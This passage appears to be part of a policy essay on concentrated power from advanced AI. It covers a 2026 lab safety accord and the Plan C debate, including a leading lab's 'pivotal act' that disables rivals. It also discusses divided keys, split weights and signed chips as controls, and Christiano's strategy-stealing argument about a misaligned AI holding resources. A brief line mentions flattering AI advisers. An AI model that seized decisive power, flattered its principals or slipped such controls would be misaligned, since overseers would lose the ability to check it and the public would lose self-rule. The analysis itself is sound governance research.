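In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord does not merge the companies or create a regulator, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

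The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed, by 31 December, to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

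Outside auditors could be a check on secret loyalties, but only if they can examine the models and training data closely enough to detect such loyalties and are independent of the companies that pay them. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) complains of a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her question is fair, though she has a commercial interest in stricter rules because she runs a company that sells accredited assurance services of this kind.

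Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force. That would make it harder for a company to abandon its promises, but all five dated commitments are checks on companies, and none lets Congress or the courts see how the president uses AI. An administration task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, negotiated the dates.

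## Could concentrated power be temporary?

People who fear lasting rule by a few might still accept concentrated power if it were sure to end. In late 2026 Scott Alexander and Vitalik Buterin argued about Plan C, a proposal in which the most safety-minded AI companies would hold a decisive lead only temporarily.

### Plan C in its defenders' terms

Alexander defends Plan C in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is the view that people who think AI might kill everyone should leave the companies building it, and that companies and countries should stop building it whatever their rivals do. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks his first choice, a worldwide pause or "Plan A", probably won't happen, and that Plan C worked in many of the futures where humanity survives.

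The plan has four steps:

1. The safety-minded companies race ahead. If they stopped, less careful companies would catch up. Precautions also cost time and money, and the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford them.
2. When AI is about to become dangerous, the leading companies agree on a pause among themselves, which takes fewer signatures than a worldwide one.
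3. They spend their lead on alignment. Amodei, arguing for a general slowdown, gives a reason to think that time is worth more now than it was a few years ago. He compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone much.
4. They release the resulting AI just before their rivals catch up.

EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, in which the leader also halts rival development worldwide and distributes the gains afterwards. In the four-step version, the leader has a deadline it doesn't control, because rivals will soon have similar AI whether or not the leader keeps its word. But a worldwide halt stops rivals from catching up, so the leader decides when the emergency is over.

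But the deadline may come too soon. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a usable lead of less than a month. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight models, but the companies that matter most for Plan C are other closed ones, which are closer to the leader. A leader that needed two years for alignment would have a strong reason to want the halt, but the halt would remove the deadline that kept its power temporary.

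A company can also keep its power after releasing a model. It can sell access to everyone and still decide who gets cut off, what the model refuses to do, and what its successors will value. According to CA23, Anthropic's real strategy ends in a gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step that removes the danger for good, such as disabling every rival project. Whoever took that step would have decided for the whole world before returning any power.

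### Buterin's objections and Alexander's reply

Buterin's moral objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* uses one of Alexander's own ideas from the 2010s. Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one because it works equally well for anyone. Buterin considers racing for superintelligence symmetric, because a lead is just as useful to a company that wrongly believes it is virtuous.

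His practical objections start with mistrust. EconoTimes reports him as saying that if several laboratories followed Plan C, each might see a competitor's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public. This could make the second step fail, because a laboratory a month behind has the most to gain from secretly continuing through the pause, and the leader knows it. Pressure to keep the lead would also encourage laboratories to be secretive and to trust fewer people.

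Buterin also worries about dependence on a few firms. He argues that the AI labs' plans for sharing wealth are aimed mainly at citizens of their own countries, and that people elsewhere would have no binding legal claim. So a company could keep every promise and still leave most of the world relying on its goodwill.

Alexander accepts that the leading companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he doesn't think the better side should then surrender. In a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he says he wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace answers with a different comparison. Drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy.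 Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens' group or arrest it too.

These comparisons differ mainly in whether anyone has the power to stop both sides. Nobody can stop both armies in Ukraine, but in Pace's Mexico example the government can still stop both groups. Pace's analogy is better if governments can still restrain every AI company. If they can't or won't, it becomes hard to avoid Alexander's question about who should win. But his nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because a country can deter an attack without being ahead, whereas Plan C works only for whoever is in the lead.

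Buterin's alternatives would keep anyone from having a decisive lead. He suggests spreading defensive technology, giving people wider access to open-weight models, and creating a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions, along with cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Splitting a model's weights is pointless if anyone can download all of them, so open weights and split weights can't apply to the same model. Combining them makes most sense if countries share control of the most dangerous models and the public gets the rest.

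### Why the promise is hard to keep

Suppose a leader has promised to return its power but would gain *K* by breaking that promise. If it does, there is a chance *q* that others will be able to punish it, in which case it would lose *F*. A purely selfish leader keeps the promise only if *qF* is greater than *K*.

If the punishment is ten times as large as the gain, *q* has to be above 10%. A court can easily meet that standard today against a company that breaks a contract. Against a company whose AI could defeat the police and the army, *q* might be close to zero, and then even an enormous penalty wouldn't deter it. The promise therefore becomes less believable as the leader gains power, and is least believable when it falls due. Reputation doesn't help much either. Companies usually keep promises partly because they will need people's trust again, but a leader with general rule wouldn't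 need it.

The leader might still give up power because it has a conscience, wants admiration, or is unsure of its own strength. Its staff might also refuse to help it stay in power, but their refusal would matter only for as long as it needs them.

A sincere leader could also hold on to power too long. Suppose they believe that handing over power now carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of waiting cuts the remaining risk by a third. If they think each year of delay loses 1% of the future's value, they should wait two years, because a third year would reduce the risk by only 0.7 percentage points. If they think the loss is only 0.1%, they should wait seven years. People in power tend to underestimate how much their rule harms everyone else, so even a sincere leader could easily wait too long.

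The date itself may be unclear. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that a company promising to pause under certain conditions has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies don't tend to do. He prefers that one company pause its capabilities work first, on its own terms, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. This promise is much easier to believe because the company makes the sacrifice at the start, and all it promises to do later is resume training, which it wants to do anyway.

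### Expiry dates, divided keys and outside vetoes

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. If two legislative chambers and a president each have an independent, even chance of wanting a law to continue, the law survives seven times in eight when all three must agree to repeal it, but only one time in eight when all three must agree to renew it. Lawfare notes that many American state laws and bills on AI lack sunset clauses.

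The calculation assumes that the three decide independently, which is unlikely in a crisis. Who decides on renewal matters even more. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit. A parliament containing only his supporters renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

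Sunset clauses are also better suited to a power to forbid than to power over AI capability. A government's power to require licenses ends when the licensing law expires, but a company still has its model after a legal deadline passes. Buterin's proposal for chips that need new signatures every week comes closer to making capability itself expire, provided nobody can build or alter chips to run without the signatures.

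Divided keys would require several parties to agree before anyone could use a system. Their value depends on how many must agree. In this example there are three keyholders, each with an independent 20% chance of giving in to a wrongful request and a 20% chance of refusing a legitimate one:

| Who must agree | Wrongful use goes ahead | Legitimate use fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single keyholder | 20% | 20% |
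| Any two of three | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 0.8% | 49% |

Requiring all three keyholders to agree protects very well against abuse but would block half the legitimate uses, including urgent ones. Requiring two of the three is a reasonable compromise. Neither rule helps much if one government can bully all the keyholders or a superhuman AI can persuade them.

Splitting a model's weights also slows it down. If its layers sat in three countries 10,000 kilometres apart, the signal would have to travel round all three for every word or part of a word. Light in optical fibre takes about 50 milliseconds per leg, which limits each answer to roughly seven words a second. A scientist could tolerate that speed, but it would be too slow to stop a fast cyberattack, even though the system could work on many answers at once. The pieces would also have to stay apart permanently, because anyone who collected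 them all even once could keep a copy.

Some of MIRI's allies and staff would go further and give outsiders a veto over the companies. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a plan to survive superintelligence doesn't count as a plan if it fails whenever the head of a company refuses. Plan C fails that test because companies have to volunteer for every step. But an outside body could use a veto only if it knew what a company was doing and could physically stop it. It would also need its own way of judging whether the danger had passed, or it would have to rely on the company's AI to judge.

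Verified limits on use would provide some of that knowledge. Inspectors could check that a large data centre ran only approved models, so rivals could pause without relying on each other's word. Inspectors would also have to account for hidden chips, better algorithms that need fewer chips, and developers who don't know what their own systems have done. In July, for example, OpenAI took four days to connect its own agents with a break-in that the victim had already announced.

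### Rome, wartime Britain and the Baruch Plan

From about 500 to 202 BC, the Roman Republic appointed dozens of dictators. A consul named each one for a particular job, such as fighting a war or holding an election, and the dictator had to step down when the job was finished or after about six months. Nearly all of them seem to have done so, though the surviving accounts date from centuries later and are partly legend. The consuls and the Senate stayed in place, and the dictator's soldiers were citizens who expected to go home after the campaign.

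Sulla took Rome in 82 BC with an army that depended on him for land and money. He became dictator with no time limit, had many opponents killed, and rewrote the constitution. He then resigned within about three years, though nobody could have forced him to. Other politicians undid much of his constitution within a decade, but the precedent he had set remained. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC.

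The comparison with AI is strongest for the soldiers. The time limit on Roman dictators worked while the army wasn't personally loyal to the dictator, and a loyal AI workforce would be like Sulla's veterans, but more obedient. The comparison is weaker for the period after Sulla, because senators could still kill Caesar and later rulers also died, whereas a regime run by AI might outlast its founder.

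Britain's wartime government had sweeping powers over people and property from May 1940, and held more than a thousand people without trial. Parliament had to renew the powers every year. It repeatedly postponed the general election until July 1945, when voters removed Winston Churchill weeks after victory in Europe. He resigned the day the results came out. The main emergency powers expired in February 1946, but Parliament had moved many of the economic controls into another law, and food rationing lasted until 1954. Compulsory identity cards, introduced under a separate 1939 law, lasted until 1952.

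This gives some hope that the power to forbid could be temporary, since even a government that had just won a world war gave most of its special powers back. But that government had needed millions of soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who now wanted normal life to return. The war also had a clear end when Germany surrendered, whereas the danger from AI may not.

The closest parallel to Plan C is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would stop making bombs and get rid of the ones it had, but only once the controls worked. No country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up, and wanted to keep its veto. A United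 Nations commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Each side asked the other to give something up first. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had a monopoly, and trust them to disarm later. The Americans tested two more bombs that July. A laboratory that asked its rivals to halt now in return for a share later would face the same suspicion.

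The Baruch Plan's failure doesn't prove that such offers always fail, because Stalin's bomb project was already under way and he might have rejected any terms. It is also somewhat hopeful that the United States was the only nuclear power for four years, a far longer lead than any AI company has now, and didn't become ruler of the world. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and millions of AI workers could perhaps run a foreign country, which bombs can't do.

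### Slowing down by law

Amodei wants laws to restrain AI companies before any of them is strong enough to ignore the law. These laws would add to a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI (Amodei). His September plan begins by giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, followed by common limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

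The most specific part of Amodei's later proposal is a waiting period before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to build and needs help from the previous one. A company would then produce about three generations a year, or 2.7 with a 14-day wait before using each new model and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model during the wait. But a fixed wait matters more as AI research speeds up. If a generation took only 30 days, a 60-day wait would cut the rate of progress to a third.

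The gap between 14 days and 90 gives some idea of how much one company thinks it can do alone. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that no laboratory can slow down alone. The signatories wanted the tools to slow down later, with a third party's support, but weren't yet asking for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

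This handles the commitment problem much better than Plan C does. Courts can still punish Anthropic, so *q* is high. Nobody gains general rule, so nobody has to hand it back. The companies keep their capability, and the government gains a power to forbid. Such powers tend to annoy enough people to create pressure to relax them. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, makes a similar point about stopping AI altogether. She thinks the risk of failing to restart for an extremely long time is low, since people are unlikely to forget something so valuable.

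The proposal is more vulnerable to delay and to foreign rivals. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) notes that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI might go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei also opposes a pause and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Democracies would therefore still be trying to stay ahead of China, which would have the same reason for suspicion as a trailing laboratory under Plan C. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is more optimistic about acting first in the United States. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from or steal.

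Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Irving's objection applies here too, because the evidence would be ambiguous and the company judging it would have a lot of money at stake. Karpf points out that Anthropic was advertising a possible market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. A law could give the judgement about safety to someone else, but it would need to define what counts as too fast and specify who checks. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks nobody has worked this out yet, and warns that if nobody does, policymakers will rush to adopt a flawed version.

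## What would be lost without decentralised experimentation?

A world whose leader gave power back after thirty years could still have lost a great deal, if nobody had been free to try new ways of living in the meantime. The classic defence of that freedom is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought people should be free to carry out "experiments of living" at their own risk, as long as they didn't harm others, so that everyone could see in practice how different ways of life turned out.

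Part of Mill's case for experimentation is that people learn from it. He accepts that few people's experiments would improve on established practice, but thinks that without those few, life would become "a stagnant pool". Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen similarly argue, in a draft paper discussed in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), that most unusual moral visions are mistaken, but a few, like that of the first people to oppose slavery, are real advances.

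Mill also thinks it matters that people choose their own lives. He says a sensible person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thinks replacing living people with them would be a considerable loss. Other people could perhaps guide someone along a good path and out of harm's way, but that person would get no practice in judging and deciding. Mill compares these abilities to muscles, which grow only with use.

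After the transition, an AI might be able to predict how every way of life would turn out, and a wise central authority could then assign each person the one that suited them best. People would have nothing left to learn from experiments. Mill's argument allows for this, since he defends diversity as a good thing until people become far better at seeing every side of a question. But nobody in that world would have chosen their life, and better predictions can't settle how bad that would be, because it is a question about values. Many people happily let a doctor choose their medicine, but far fewer would let an official choose their religion, however good the official's record.

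Mill's historical evidence for the learning argument is weak. He credits Europe's progress entirely to the variety of its peoples and classes, and says China stood still for thousands of years because everyone there followed the same rules. Europe and China also differed in many other ways, and Mill greatly underrated how much China had changed and invented.

### Knowledge that nobody can collect

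Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives a different reason to let people make their own decisions: they know things a planner doesn't. He means facts about a particular time and place, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics can't convey such facts, because compiling them requires lumping together things that differ in quality or location. Prices do pass on what matters, so if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine.

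AI may weaken this argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a company with a headquarters and several local managers, like a chain of cafés. When only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the company does better if the managers own the cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what their neighbourhoods like. But AI can turn much of this knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and it lets headquarters manage more cafés at once.

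Suppose there are 100 cafés, and a manager working alone gets a fifth of the return on extra effort that she would get by working with headquarters. If headquarters can handle only 50 cafés, then under the formula central ownership is certain to be better once coordination multiplies the return on effort by about 2.4. If headquarters can handle all 100, that threshold falls to 1.2. Similar coordination began long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

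Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to centralise decisions significantly, though they think people might keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times. A more lasting limit on centralisation is that nobody can collect data on a way of life nobody has tried. A company's headquarters can learn which biscuits sell in Leeds, but if a new kind of family or school would change what its members want, evidence of how it works won't exist until some people live that way. An AI could try to simulate the result, but people would have little reason to trust the simulation until they had compared it with real experiments.

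### Postrel's five rules

Virginia Postrel asks which rules let people use their own knowledge and still cooperate with strangers. Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, which she adapted from her 1998 book, gives five principles with examples:

1. Let individuals and groups act on what they know. When the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966, the state wanted him to pass a test in the old-fashioned styles his precision cuts had replaced. He eventually made the regulators promise to change it.
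2. Apply the basic rules to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. A standard shipping container fits on trains, lorries and ships whether it holds chainsaws or dolls.
3. Let people make commitments that others can rely on. The economist Hernando de Soto imagines going into business in Peru with a friend. He has a button-making machine and the friend has the contacts to sell the buttons, but they can't enforce a 60–40 split. So the friend works with a relative instead, who makes worse buttons.
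4. Protect criticism, competition and feedback. In 1970 Toyota learned that Volkswagen could change the dies on a large press in two hours, half the time Toyota took. It eventually got its own time down to three minutes, and competition forced American carmakers to rethink their methods too.
5. Let people create more specific rules within the general ones, and compete for members. A fundamentalist university and a freewheeling one can each set their own rules, because students and staff who dislike them can leave.

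Toner finds that several AI policies fit these principles. Transparency helps people act on their own knowledge, make commitments and criticise, and openly released models support decentralised use and testing. But she can't easily match defensive technology to any of the five. This may be because failures in most of Postrel's examples, such as a bad haircut, hurt mainly the people who take part, while a failed experiment with a pathogen could kill people who had no part in it.

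### How many experiments are affordable?

A simple hypothetical model shows how much this difference matters. Suppose each experiment has a random quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and everyone can copy the best one. The results of *n* independent experiments divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length. The best result is one gap below the top, so its expected quality is *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 0.5 for one experiment, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. Each additional experiment raises the expected quality of the best result, but by less than the one before.

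Now suppose each experiment also has a 2% chance of ruining everyone. The probability that none does is 0.98^*n*, so the expected value is 0.98^*n* × *n*/(*n* + 1), which peaks at seven experiments. But if a failure ruins only the experiment itself, the value keeps rising with more experiments.

| Number of experiments | Expected value if a failure ruins everyone | Expected value if a failure ruins only that experiment |
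|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

With fifty experiments, containing the failures raises the expected value from 0.36 to 0.98. Changing the number of experiments can't raise it as much. If failures spread, and each experiment has a chance *r* of ruining everyone, the best number of experiments is roughly 1/√*r*. Cutting the risk a hundredfold, from 2% to 0.02%, therefore raises the best number from about seven to 70. So a society that wants a lot of freedom should mostly work on limiting the harm experiments do to outsiders. For example, banning one kind of pathogen research might make thousands of other experiments safe to allow.

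The model also contains an argument for stasis. In the model, people have nothing to fall back on if every experiment turns out badly. If they instead already have a society worth 0.7, the best number of experiments at a 2% risk falls from seven to five. If their society is worth more than about 0.82, even one such experiment isn't worthwhile. People who are satisfied with the world can therefore oppose dangerous experiments without misjudging the odds. They have much less reason to oppose contained experiments, because they can ignore the results they don't like.

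Two of the assumptions favour experimentation. The first is that everyone can recognise the best result and copy it. If nobody could, the average person would live in a society worth 0.5, however many societies there were. The second is that the experiments are independent. If fifty communities all took advice from the same AI model, they might try much the same thing, and we would learn little more from fifty experiments than from one.

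However, assuming an even spread of quality may undervalue experiments if, as Mill thought, only a few are any good. Suppose that one experiment in a thousand is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. If each experiment carries a 2% risk of ruin, the best number to run is about 48, but the chance of success is so low that people who already have a decent society should not try.

None of this accounts for the value of choosing how to live. Seven experiments may be enough to find a good arrangement, but Mill compares a life to a coat, which fits someone only if it is made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse.

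### Experiments that harm their own members

An experiment can be an atrocity even if it harms no outsiders. A community might enslave some of its members or torture dissidents, and in the model this would be one low-quality result among many.

Mill discusses a milder case, the Mormons of his time, who practised polygamy. He deeply disapproved of it and thought it violated the principle of liberty by chaining half the community. But he opposed using force against people who had moved to a remote desert to live by their own laws, provided they did not attack anyone and allowed "perfect freedom of departure". He thought outsiders could send missionaries to argue with them.

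The freedom to leave rules out slavery and prison camps, but it does little for people who can't use it, such as children, people with no money, and people who have never learned that other ways of life exist. Mill does not think liberty gives parents absolute control over their children. He complains that people often claim as freedom what is really power over someone else, and he wants the state to compel parents to educate their children and to check the results with public examinations. He also calls it a crime to bring someone into existence without at least the ordinary chances of a desirable life. The same principle would apply to artificial minds, if people could create ones that suffer.

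So even a world of free experiments needs some authority with the power to forbid. It would have to be able to inspect communities to find out whether they were holding people against their will, and be strong enough to free anyone who was held. This is much less than general rule, but people would still have to agree on what to forbid, and those who disagree about how to raise children will disagree about this too. Communities under common rules are one way to organise such a world, though the rules would have to protect the people inside each community as well as its neighbours.

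### Could a central authority run the experiments?

A government can also run experiments, and it can make it easier to tell what caused the results. For example, it could randomly assign schools to two teaching methods and measure the same results in both. When people choose their own experiments, those who try something new often already differ from everyone else, so it is hard to tell whether the new approach caused the result.

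Mill would let the government take part in social experiments but not control them all. He thinks state schools, if they exist at all, should be one among many competing experiments. Because government operations "tend to be everywhere alike", he sees the state as more useful as a "central depository" that collects what others have learned and passes it on. His general principle is to spread power as widely as efficiency allows, but to centralise information as much as possible. AI makes centralising information much easier, and whoever collects it doesn't need to decide what everyone does.

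Postrel gives the example of Alanya, Turkey, where overfishing in the 1970s led to sometimes violent conflict. The local fishing cooperative spent more than a decade trying out ways to share the fishing spots, and settled on a rota that gives each boat a turn at the good ones. Anyone who takes a spot out of turn meets the crew whose turn it is. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whom Postrel quotes, officials could not have designed the rules without staff working there full-time for an extended period. The government's role was to allow such arrangements by law and accept the cooperative's list each year.

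A central authority also decides which questions to test and what counts as success. It might compare two tax systems, but it is unlikely to test whether people would be better off without a central authority. Mill feared that if a government employed all the ablest people, nobody outside it would be able to criticise it. An authority with the only powerful AI would have a worse version of this problem, because any AI critics would work for it. Even a perfectly designed trial would not replace people's freedom to choose if officials assigned them to it.

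### Diversity among the people with power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) examines how many people should share power over the long-term future if the only aim is to make that future as good as possible. Its simple models suggest about 10,000 to a million, assuming those people differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

One reason to keep experimentation decentralised is moral trade, in which people with different moral views make a deal that each thinks improves the world. In an example from EA Forum's *Moral trade*, Greg cares more about animals and Paul more about poverty. Greg could donate to an anti-poverty charity in return for Paul becoming a vegetarian, and both would prefer this to making no deal.

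Forethought applies the idea to space. It assumes that most people would be content with a pleasant Milky Way and wouldn't care much about distant galaxies. A few "bodhisattvas" would want to fill those galaxies with whatever is truly best, and a few rivals would want them for something incompatible. Both groups could acquire the galaxies by giving up little, and would share them in proportion to their numbers. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one in 10,000 people, then 25 randomly chosen rulers would achieve about 0.25% of the possible value on average. Ten thousand would achieve 43%, and a million would achieve 50%, which is the most this model allows. Small groups do badly because they probably contain no bodhisattvas.

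When more people share power, it is also easier to pay for what Forethought calls moral public goods, which are things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on such a cause a hundredth as much as a dollar spent on themselves. Nobody would give alone. But if 200 people agree to give a dollar each, each of them gets $2 worth of what they want for $1. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively concludes that power should be spread relatively widely and that people should have better ways to coordinate.

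Diversity could improve moral thinking as well. A dictator might hear only from flatterers, including flattering AI systems, whereas people of equal power can more safely disagree with each other. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from replacing one ruler with between ten and a hundred. Those rulers would need to be very different from one another, and a hundred employees of one AI company who staged a coup together probably wouldn't be.

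The costs of sharing power among more people include conflict, difficulty coordinating, and a greater chance that one of them wants to destroy everything. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one such person could succeed alone, but if one could, adding people would stop helping at about 10,000. The experiment model has the same trade-off. The numbers come from rough guesses, and Forethought thinks the best number of people is probably higher than its models suggest, partly because coups are unfair and tend to select bad rulers.

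The galaxy model depends heavily on what counts as value. It assigns a happy Milky Way almost no value compared with the rest of the universe, so anyone who thinks a happy Milky Way would already be most of what matters should see much less benefit in adding bodhisattvas. The models also show hardly any loss if only a million people, about one in 8,000 of those alive, have a say. Mill would consider excluding everyone else a serious loss in itself, even if the million governed wisely.

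Moral trade also needs protection. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that people might try to extract concessions by threatening to create things others hate, and that carrying out those threats could make the future worse than nothing. Preventing such threats requires some power to ban things, but a majority could use that power to ban what is most valuable. Even with good rules, competition might favour groups that care about little except growth, leaving fewer people who want to trade for anything else.

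## Can a decentralised future stay good under competition?

If nobody seizes control over everyone else, and people build AI systems that reliably do what their owners want, communities can live as they like. But they still compete for land, energy and security, and the groups best at gaining power may not have the best values. In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether a good future could survive such competition over the very long run. By goodness he means things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak, any of which might put a group at a disadvantage against competitors that do without it.

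### Labour, waste and locusts

Carlsmith thinks people often mix up several different problems here. One is that human labour will stop being competitive. He considers this almost certain in the long run, but it doesn't mean that human values lose. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children benefit. An AI could replace the guard and leave the rest as it was. (Whether people would keep enough political power to direct such AIs is a separate question, about the state.)

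Another problem is competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race. Imagine two groups that own 100 stars each, with 200 unclaimed stars between them. Each group can burn its own stars as fuel to reach the new ones, and its share of the new ones is proportional to the fuel it burns. Each does best by burning 50, even if it dislikes the waste, because by burning fewer it would lose more new stars than it saved. Both finish with 150. If they had agreed to split the unclaimed stars evenly, both would have 200. Since both prefer the agreement, the only difficulty is making sure they keep to it, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help with that.

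The hardest problem involves what he calls "locust-like" values. A locust wants to grow and consume resources as an end in itself. If one of the two groups cares only about gaining new stars, it will burn all 100 of its own. The other group's best response is to burn about 41, which leaves it with 117 stars in total, while the locusts take 141 of the new ones.

Bargaining still helps a little, because it can remove waste that both sides dislike. The other group could offer the locusts 142 new stars to call off the race, and would then have 158. That is well short of 200, because the locusts' willingness to burn everything gives them the stronger position. If they also enjoy the burning, as Carlsmith's locusts do, they will go on burning whatever they own, because a deal doesn't make them want what the other group wants.

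### The strategy-stealing assumption

Locusts are a problem for an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and each could copy whatever the AI did to gain influence. By symmetry, every group should do as well as the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the influence over the future. The assumption is that humans can copy any strategy, and that doing so brings them influence they can use later for whatever they decide they want.

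This is plausible if the AI wants, say, paperclips. Humans and the AI would save, expand and defend themselves in the same way, and would differ only in what they finally did with the resources. Against locusts it looks weaker, since the winning strategy may be to burn the very things that humans wanted to use. Carlsmith lists several other ways it could fail:

- Good people may refuse to lie, steal or break promises.
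- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but that is a small sample of the political systems that are possible.
- Human bodies are frail, and protecting them costs something that an AI need not spend.
- An agent that doesn't care what its successors value saves the cost of keeping them loyal.
- Some values may be easier than others to spread by persuasion.
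- Careful people stop to think while reckless ones expand.

Compassion can also be a weakness in bargaining. Suppose a compassionate group values its own victory at 100, its rival's victory at 70 and a ruined world at 0, while the rival values its own victory at 100 and everything else at 0. Either side could start a war, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining the world, so war is worth 60 to whoever starts it. The compassionate group would rather surrender, which is worth 70 to it, but the rival would get nothing by surrendering. The rival can therefore credibly threaten war, and the compassionate group can't. Lower enmity between teams made everyone safer in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, but here it makes the more compassionate side lose. Christiano's symmetry argument works best when one side's loss is always the other's gain, which isn't true if both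 can lose everything.

### Reinvesting everything, or only 90%

Shares of power can change without anyone threatening anyone. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and each year their machines produce output worth 5% of their wealth. One group, the expanders, reinvests all of its output. The other, the spenders, reinvests 90% and uses the rest for music, holidays and looking after the old. The expanders' wealth grows by 5% a year and the spenders' by 4.5%. The table shows the spenders' share of total wealth in this economy and in a much faster one, where annual output is 30% of wealth.

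| Years | Spenders' share, output 5% of wealth | Spenders' share, output 30% of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 44% | 24% |
| 100 | 38% | 9% |
| 200 | 28% | 0.9% |
| 500 | 8% | less than 0.001% |

After a century in the slower economy, the spenders are about 80 times as rich as when they started, and only they have spent anything on enjoying life. Their falling share of wealth hurts them only if the expanders can use their larger share against them, for example by outbidding them for scarce land or building a bigger army.

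The result also depends on the spenders using a fixed proportion of their output. If they instead spent a fixed sum each year, equal to a tenth of their first year's output, their share would never fall below 47%. Keeping a limited number of people in comfort would therefore reduce their share very little, while a way of life that grew more lavish with the economy would eventually lose them nearly all of it.

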